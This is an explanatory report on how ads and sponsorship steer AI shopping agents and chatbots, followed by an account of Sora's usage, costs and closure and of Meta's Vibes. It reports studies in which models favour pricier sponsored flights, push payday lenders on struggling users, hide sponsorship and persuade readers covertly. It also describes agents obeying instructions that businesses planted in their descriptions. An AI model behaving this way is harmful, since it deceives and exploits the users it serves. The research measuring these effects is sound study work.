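The first two rows are the researchers' figures, and the other two are calculated from their estimates, assuming the rest of the page stays the same. With all three models, the "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chance of being chosen. For Claude, the 95% interval has almost no effect at one end and a drop from 10% to 7.8% at the other.

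A seller who buys an ad usually gets a better position along with the "sponsored" label. With Claude and GPT-4.1, the top row helped sales more than the label hurt them, making the sponsored product about two and a half times as likely to sell with Claude and about twice as likely with GPT-4.1. With Gemini, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Paid placement in a shop can therefore still affect what an agent chooses for its user, even if the agent's objective doesn't include revenue. Perplexity's remark fits these agents poorly, since they discounted the ads only slightly.

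The shop's own endorsement had a much stronger effect. A shop could have steered these agents more by giving "Overall Pick" to its most profitable products than by selling labelled ads.

Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced its effect, and the effect persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a screenshot. Different models favoured different positions. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude favoured the middle two. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Results for models from 2025 may therefore not apply to their successors.

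The agents also made plain mistakes. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time. Mistakes like these can benefit a sponsor even if the agent has no commercial instructions, because an agent that overlooks small advantages can be influenced more by a listing's position and labels.

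Sellers can also influence agents by rewriting product descriptions, without paying the shop. The researchers had a language model rewrite one product's description using the shop's sales figures, and forbade it to invent features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini, with standard errors of about 1.3 points. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one for a phone cover raised its share by 23.6 points.

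The mock shop was simpler than a real one. Agents couldn't open a product page or ask the user a question. The experiment can show what changes an agent's choice, but usually not whether the change makes the user worse off, because only the tests with one clearly better product had a correct choice.

### Agents taking the first offer

When sellers also use agents, the timing of an offer can matter more than its place on a page. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Microsoft, simulated a market in which software agents bought from other software agents. Each buying agent received a request, such as certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating, and was told to meet every requirement at the lowest price. It could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay.

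Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference, which is smaller than the 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first given in the paper's abstract. Those percentages would fit a sample of only 15 choices, with 9 for the first offer and 2 for the third. If the sample was that small, the true share for first offers could be anywhere from about a third to over 80%.

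An agent that always takes the first offer loses the buyer nothing if the offers are equally good, but it can overpay if prices differ. If three businesses each quote a random price between $10 and $20, with every price equally likely, the first offer averages $15 and the cheapest averages $12.50, so the agent overpays by $2.50 on average. An operator could sell faster delivery of offers without showing the user anything that looked like an ad. It could also remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a deadline and presenting them together.

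Holding the offers would help only if their order in the list didn't matter, and the two studies had different results on this. In the simulated market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of their position in the search results. In the mock shop, position affected both models' choices, even with plain text lists. The results may differ because the buying agents in the simulated market could question several businesses before paying, which made the original order less important. A small sample could also have hidden a moderate effect.

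Lengthening the search results from three businesses to 100 reduced the total benefit to consumers by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, so the first offer was more likely to be bad.

Some businesses planted false instructions in their descriptions, telling agents to choose them or avoid their competitors. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that did this, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

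All the customers and businesses in this market were invented, and nobody paid the operator for a better position. The preference for first offers therefore can't be a sign of a commercial objective, although a company with one could exploit it.

### Chatbots told to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models handled a conflict of interest as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, encouraged the assistant to give priority to a few sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. In the first test, the model could recommend a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias for or against a particular airline would average out.

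Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight over half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book an unsponsored flight, and the researchers checked whether the model still mentioned the sponsored alternative and, if so, how it described that flight.

| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Described the sponsored alternative more favourably | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
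|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next (Alibaba) | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

The first results column comes from the first test. The other two come from the second test and count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Their ranges cover richer and poorer users and different reasoning settings, with margins of error of up to about 16 percentage points.

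The models that favoured the sponsor least were not the most open about it. Claude hardly ever praised the sponsored flight above the one the user had asked for, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues call this concealment, but a model with no instruction to disclose a sponsor might just leave it out. A website could add its own label, but if nobody discloses the sponsorship, the user is uninformed either way.

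The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. Most of the newer models stated the price, but GPT-3.5 left it out in more than 80% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time on average to users who seemed well off, and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poor. Rich passengers can more easily afford an extra $700, but they would have got little for it. When a user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time.

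Wu and colleagues also tested sponsors that could harm the user. They told models to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A user in serious financial trouble then asked for advice. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of replies, but the other nine models in the published comparison did so in at least 60%. Every model had a reason to refuse under the instruction, since an expensive loan would probably make the user's situation worse.

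### How well the results hold up

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten newer open models and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model in each test. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%.

All 200 replies from the OpenAI models promoted a payday lender, as did 958 of the 1,000 from the open models. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a reply warning against payday loans would also count. They found no errors in 30 replies checked by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2%. A sample that small cannot rule out an overcount of almost 10%, but the rate would still be very high.

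The exact rates depend on the judge. Both teams used GPT-4o to judge the flight recommendations. When Maier and colleagues gave the same replies from the open models to three different judges, the sponsored share was 47%, 65% or 71%. The judges disagreed even more about undisclosed sponsorship, which one found in 5% of replies and the other two found in about a third. The figures for concealment are therefore less reliable than those for recommendations, where the judges agreed that models often favoured the sponsor.

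The replication also tested whether a model weighs the operator's revenue against the user's benefit, as in the objective *U* + λ*R*. The researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the site earned a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%, which on a $1,350 fare is $13.50, $135 or $270. A model maximising that objective should recommend the sponsored flight more often as *R* rises.

The share of sponsored recommendations rose from 78% to 82% for a user with $50,000 but fell from 15% to 10% for a user with $500. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 had a much larger effect, about 80 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved as if every sponsor got the same bonus, whatever it paid, and the user's lack of money could outweigh that bonus. Wu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested also responded more consistently to the user's finances than to the commission.

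Users could largely undo the instruction. When Maier and colleagues added a request to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked almost as well, at 2.4% and 6.5%, although the paper's title credits the table. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser still left sponsored recommendations at 20.1% and 16.5%. Giving the model a rule for choosing seems to help most. However, the model was shown both flights, and no rule could recover a product that the operator had left out.

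Instructions from the operator were less dependable. Telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest lowered the rate at which it recommended the sponsored flight from 45% to 26%. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended that flight more than 90% of the time after such an instruction. This result is odd and should be tested again.

Both teams studied how models behave under a written instruction, which an operator can add or delete in seconds. Training affects how far a model follows it, and presumably explains why Grok and Claude responded so differently to the same instruction. In the mock shop, where agents had no instruction to favour anyone, the "Sponsored" label made a product slightly less attractive to them.

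Meta trained its ad-writing model on clicks, but neither team trained a model to earn money from sponsors. A model trained to do so might favour sponsors even if its prompt didn't mention them. These experiments can't show how strong that effect would be.

### People buying from a persuasive chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly made one in five books in each set of results sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

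| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Score for spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% (18.3–26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% (22.5–31.2) | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% (56.4–65.9) | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6–60.4) | 35.1% |
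| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% (35.9–45.5) | 9.5% |

Replacing search with a conversation made little difference by itself. When the chatbot was told to persuade people, about 34 more in every 100 chose a sponsored book than when it described all the books neutrally.

The persuasive chatbots praised sponsored books and tailored the case for them to the reader. They wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the alternatives, and often added caveats to the alternatives. They rarely made things up. Choosing a sponsored book was most strongly associated with these caveats and with flat descriptions of the other books. The models chose these tactics during the conversation, so the association doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. But it suggests that a check for false claims about the sponsored product would miss much of the persuasion.

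Labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors give a 95% interval from a reduction of 12.5 points to an increase of 1.1. Labels may help somewhat, but even the largest reduction in that range would leave about 49% of people choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers tested the labels in a second study, two weeks after the first.

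In relative terms, the labels cut readers' choices of sponsored books by about 9%, a little less than the 11% to 21% drop in an agent's chance of choosing a labelled product in the mock shop. Unlike the agents, the readers had a chatbot arguing for the labelled books.

When the chatbot was instructed to persuade readers, but wasn't instructed to hide it, only 22.3% of them reported any bias. This suggests that many people wouldn't notice if ChatGPT gave less than its best answer, at least in one session, although Altman has argued that they would quickly lose trust in it. Readers who used the chatbots rated their experience more highly than those who used search, but were no more confident that their book suited them.

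To measure how much people valued the book they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion created real conviction. The evidence is weak, because most people in every condition took the dollar, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The test also can't distinguish a book someone would have paid $2 for from one they would have loved.

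After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search condition it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Some participants evidently minded what the chatbot had done, but most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it.

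Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were on average no worse or more expensive than the others, and readers didn't pay for them. The flights in Wu and colleagues' study cost almost twice as much as the alternative, but no real passenger had to decide whether to book one. These results don't show how often a chatbot could persuade someone to spend an extra $700, and people might check more carefully before spending that much.

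The two studies also seem to disagree about whether the choice of model matters. Wu and colleagues found large differences between models, while Salvi and colleagues found no significant ones. The instructions can explain much of this. The flight assistants had discretion, which Claude often used in the user's favour, whereas the book chatbots were told to persuade. A model's restraint may therefore protect people only when the operator allows it. The book experiment also had only about 80 readers per model in each condition, so it could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

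*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier study of personalised ads inserted into chatbot answers, found that prompting models to advertise lowered their performance by about 2% on certain benchmarks. Users who judge an assistant by how well it answers their other questions would probably not notice such a small decline.

### From a mock shop to a deployed assistant

Suppose a researcher finds that a deployed assistant recommends sponsored boots 60% of the time, although only 20% of the boots on sale are sponsored. Four different causes could produce this result. Sponsors may have paid to be first in the list that the assistant reads, and the model may favour products near the top, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. The operator may have added a sentence to the system prompt that favours sponsored products. Engineers may have trained the model on sales. The sponsored boots may also be better, since makers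 of good products have more to gain from advertising them.

The operator could tell them apart by shuffling the list, removing the sentence or restoring an earlier version of the model, then checking whether the 60% figure changed. Outside researchers can use the same model through its maker's API, but they have to supply their own list and prompt. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots promoted books because the researchers instructed them to, so the results don't show what instructions OpenAI gives ChatGPT.

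*Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that supply ads to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Evidence about the ads that reach an agent would narrow down how they might influence it, but the operator still decides how much weight they get.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which tests a shopping agent with synthetic data, cautions that the product a model selects is not a measure of how much a person benefits from it. The paper also argues for studying the questions an assistant asks, as well as its answers. An assistant that asks about ankle support but never about budget will tend to recommend more expensive boots, even if its ranker ignores sponsorship. To find out whether the recommendation served buyers, researchers would have to follow up after the purchase and ask, for example, whether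 they returned the boots.

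## What use of the video feeds showed

Sora passed a million downloads in five days, and less than six months after its release, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Most published figures for the months in between come from three sources. The app analytics firms Appfigures and Sensor Tower estimated downloads, retention and viewing time, and The Wall Street Journal reported active users and running costs, partly from unnamed people. These sources agree on the app's general course, but some of their numbers conflict, and outlets that repeat them often leave out details that change their meaning.

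### Downloads

Broderick and Bumas report in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since* that Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store chart after four days, although people needed an invitation and an iPhone. An Android version followed on 4 November 2025. Broderick and Bumas's monthly figures differ somewhat from those in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, although both articles credit Appfigures. The November figure in ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* is so close to Broderick and Bumas's that it probably comes from the same source.

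| Worldwide downloads | Neowin | Broderick and Bumas | ContentGrip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to end of October 2025 | 3.0 million | 2.7 million | – |
| November 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.3 million | 3.33 million |
| December 2025 | 2.2 million | 3.2 million | – |
| January 2026 | 1.2 million | – | – |
| February 2026 | – | – | 1.13 million |

The two December figures differ by a million, perhaps because Appfigures revised its estimate. Under either estimate, monthly downloads fell by more than 60% between November and January, then changed little in February. The 45% fall reported in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* covers only December to January.

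iPhone downloads fell from 2.7 million in the first month to 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December. Total downloads still peaked in November because the new Android version added 1.4 million that month.

Sensor Tower seems to count more downloads than Appfigures. *Top 5 Photo and Video Apps in the US* (Timothy, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimate of 1.39 million American downloads in one week of mid-November, which is over 40% of Appfigures' worldwide total for the month. By the end of December, the weekly figure had fallen 76% to 326,800. Both firms' estimates still show that interest in the app dropped quickly.

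### How many people stayed

According to the Journal, Sora peaked at about a million users and later had fewer than 500,000. Kotaku specifies that these were daily users, a detail missing from The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. The later figure is consistent with Sensor Tower's estimate of 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, which appears in Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026). If Sora had 500,000 users on a typical day and 4.7 million in a month, the average user opened it about three days a month.

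*State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) reported Sensor Tower's estimate that fewer than 8% of new Sora users were still active on day 30, compared with more than 30% for top consumer apps. Moore and Moore, who work at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in consumer AI, judged Sora very successful as a creative tool but less successful as a social app.

RCTV's *Sora Is Gone. Here's What the Numbers Actually Mean* (2026), from a trade newsletter on AI video, gives much lower figures of 2% after seven days and 1% after thirty. It credits them to Sensor Tower via Olivia Moore, but her own article gives only the 8% ceiling.

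The Journal's user count provides a rough check on the 1% figure. By late March, about ten million downloads were more than a month old. If 1% of those people used Sora on a given day, that would be 100,000 users, and 8% would be 800,000. The Journal's figure falls between the two. If the 1% figure were right, newcomers would have had to supply the other 400,000 or so, each opening the app on about 11 of their first 30 days. That seems unlikely with a seven-day retention of 2%. The 1% figure therefore looks too low, unless many of the users the Journal counted came through Sora's website and never downloaded the app.

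Sensor Tower also estimated that people who did use Sora spent an average of 13 minutes a day on it, compared with 90 on TikTok. The estimate is from a Financial Times report whose headline appears in Ben's Bites' *OpenAI hopes the Disney deal boosts Sora*. Users presumably spent some of the 13 minutes writing prompts.

### One million dollars a day or fifteen

The lower cost figure comes from the Journal. Kotaku quotes its report that Sora was "losing" roughly a million dollars a day, according to one person familiar with the matter. The Decoder describes this figure as the app's cost. The loss and the cost are almost the same if only in-app purchases count as revenue, since ContentGrip puts those at about $2.1 million in total, or $12,000 a day up to the closure announcement. But that total excludes subscriptions, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* attributes most of Sora's revenue to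 subscribers to OpenAI's paid plans. RCTV therefore overstates the gap between revenue and costs when it compares only the $2.1 million with running costs of $15 million a day.

The $15 million is an outside estimate by Forbes. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* sets out the calculation:

$$4{,}500{,}000\ \text{users}\times 25\%\times 10\ \text{clips}\times \$1.30\approx \$14.6\ \text{million a day}$$

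The $1.30 estimate is based on an assumed 40 minutes of processor time for a ten-second clip, at just under $2 an hour. OpenAI charged software developers $1 for a clip of that length, so the estimate is plausible but may be somewhat high.

The number of clips is the weaker part of the estimate. It is based on a quarter of 4.5 million people, or about 1.1 million, making videos every day, which is more than the Journal's peak for all daily users. OpenAI's early figure was almost seven million clips a day, which would cost about $9 million a day at $1.30 each.

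The Journal's figure may describe a later and smaller app. If 500,000 daily users made one and a half clips each at $1.30 a clip, the total would be just under $1 million. Both estimates could be roughly right for different months. The Journal's figure is the better evidence for the months before the closure because it came from someone with knowledge of the business, though that person is unnamed and is the only source.

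### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced the closure in a short social media message on 24 March 2026 (AP, 2026). The app and website shut down on 26 April and the API on 24 September, according to the OpenAI help page cited by 80 Level.

OpenAI told Axios that the Sora team would keep researching world simulation to advance robotics. Axios also reported that Sora was using significant computing power during an industry-wide shortage. Its article *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) linked the decision to a shift towards business products before a possible sale of shares to the public.

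The Journal's reporting is consistent with this. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI decided, under pressure from its rival Anthropic, to move computing power to coding, business products and agents. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) reports that some employees had been surprised by how many resources Sora received given the weak demand. A week earlier, the Journal had reported that Fidji Simo wanted the company to stop being distracted by "side quests".

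OpenAI ended the API as well as the feed and decided against video generation in ChatGPT, which further supports this explanation. If the feed had been the main problem, the company could have closed it and kept selling video generation to developers through the API, which had no feed.

The Decoder also reports that people inside OpenAI worried about the brand because users were making low-quality videos to attract engagement. OpenAI had banned engagement bait and said its ranking favoured creation, but neither measure seems to have kept such clips out. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, leaving it less opportunity to train a successor on reactions from the app.

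### Why people stopped using it

The simplest explanation for why people left before the closure is that the novelty wore off. Interest also faded on Instagram and YouTube, where Sora's ranker didn't control the feeds. Broderick and Bumas followed accounts that reposted Sora clips there, and found that the accounts' most successful posts all came in the first week or two after launch. In the first half of December, only 20 YouTube videos tagged #sora or #sora2 reached a million views.

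Tighter content limits arrived at almost the same time. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* described users struggling to generate anything without getting a violation error. Many early hits had used copyrighted characters such as SpongeBob and Pikachu, so the limits removed some of the most popular material. Because this happened just as the novelty was fading, timing alone can't separate the effects of the two.

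Disney's agreement in December to license more than 200 characters might have helped to separate them. Downloads kept falling, and RCTV concludes that even famous characters couldn't bring people back. That conclusion is too strong, because RCTV doesn't say when users received the characters. OpenAI and Disney dropped the deal when Sora closed, and a source told Axios that no money had changed hands.

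Weaker tuning for retention could also have made Sora lose users sooner, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Sora and the top apps. Chai's most successful reward model raised its chatbot's day-30 retention by 30% in relative terms. The same gain would have raised Sora's retention from 8% to about 10%, while top apps keep more than 30% of users. Tuning might affect a video feed more than it did a chatbot, but only an experiment inside Sora could have shown by how much.

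### Altman's pledge and his own scrolling

Altman had promised to change or discontinue Sora if most users did not feel, after six months, that it had improved their lives. OpenAI announced Sora's closure six days short of six months after the app's release, and it doesn't appear to have published any results from its wellbeing polls. Because OpenAI closed Sora over its cost, the pledge remains untested.

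In July 2026, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* that he had made himself get "addicted" to TikTok to learn from it while OpenAI was building Sora. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he deleted the app after scrolling for three hours one Saturday. According to the headline, OpenAI also killed Sora "for the same reason", but the article's own summary attributes the closure to computing costs. Altman's story is about TikTok and doesn't show whether anyone found Sora as hard to stop using.

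### A possible return without the feed

On 12 October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the video model might return. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), OpenAI was in talks with a startup that makes AI video for film-makers and was co-founded by Bill Peebles, the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. It was unclear whether the startup would receive the model's parameters, but a source expected it to have enough access to customise the model substantially.

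Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* adds that OpenAI would take a stake and that the parties had not closed the deal. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement since. Because the plan is for professional software, it would bring back the generator without the social app. Engineers would have reason to tune the model for directors' requests, and they would have no feed of their own to collect viewing data from.

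PYMNTS also describes a company taking the opposite approach, Kaon AI, which generates video in real time from a user's interests and choices. Its chief executive, Jay Dang, says it avoids algorithmic recommendation entirely. Such a product has no pool of finished clips to rank, so any engagement objective would have to act on what the software generates.

### Meta's claims for Vibes

When Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, it cited "strong early traction" in the Meta AI app, Social Media Today reported. Meta did not say how many people watched the videos. It had also said that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app tripled between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025.

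Social Media Today called the comparison a little misleading, because Vibes only arrived in September 2025 and people had no equally simple way to make such videos before. Moore and Moore date the Meta AI app itself to April 2025, which weakens the baseline further, since the 2024 figure must come from an earlier product or a different count. The claim also covers only the making of videos, which can triple even if few people watch them.

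Moore and Moore report Sensor Tower's estimate that the Meta AI app had 4.2 million daily and 26.6 million monthly users in mid-December 2025, so the average user opened it on nearly five days in thirty, compared with about three for Sora in March. Growth was mainly outside the United States. But the app has other uses, so some of these people may never have looked at Vibes. No later independent estimate of Vibes' own audience seems to be public.

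### Missing studies of viewers

No study of Sora's or Vibes' viewers appears to have measured whether generated clips hold attention as well as filmed ones, how labels change this, or how the feeds affect people's mood or use of time. The available evidence is indirect. Broderick and Bumas found that four of the top ten channels in their YouTube subscriber ranking for summer 2025 consisted entirely of AI-generated videos. Generated clips can evidently attract a large audience in an ordinary feed, but a ranking of successful channels leaves out the AI channels that nobody watched.

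An experiment on labels would need four groups. Some viewers would see filmed clips and others generated ones, and half of each group would see a label describing the clips as AI-generated. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the footage from the effect of believing that a machine made it. (The researchers would have to tell the people who saw false labels afterwards.)

Measuring time use takes a large sample, because people differ so much in how long they scroll. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people needed in each group is

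$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of daily viewing time and *δ* is the difference the researchers want to detect. If viewing time varies by 30 minutes and the difference of interest is 3 minutes, each group needs about 1,600 people. An app with half a million daily users could run such a test easily, while a university laboratory would struggle.

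### What low retention can reveal about an objective

An operator can rank clips by predicted watch time and still lose its users. Its predictions may be poor, there may be too few good clips, or people's friends may be on another app. Low retention therefore doesn't show what a product's engineers were trying to maximise.

Some people can also use a feed heavily while its average use stays low. Sora's average of 13 minutes a day could come from nine users in ten spending 3 minutes and the tenth spending 103, which is more than the TikTok average. Retention figures also miss people who use a feed heavily and then quit. Altman spent three hours on TikTok in one sitting and then deleted it, so if he was a new user, he would appear as a lost user in TikTok's day-30 figures.

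Sora's figures also leave out much of the viewing of its clips, because users could repost them to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Those companies' ranking systems then determined who saw them. Someone who opened Sora only once may have watched hundreds of its clips elsewhere.

An operator's response to falling use is more informative. A company that wanted retention above all would presumably change its ranking to favour whatever brought people back. OpenAI published its fullest description of Sora's ranking on 3 February 2026, after monthly downloads had fallen by more than 60%, and the document still listed creation among its principles. Without the ranking weights, outsiders can't tell whether the ranking itself had changed.
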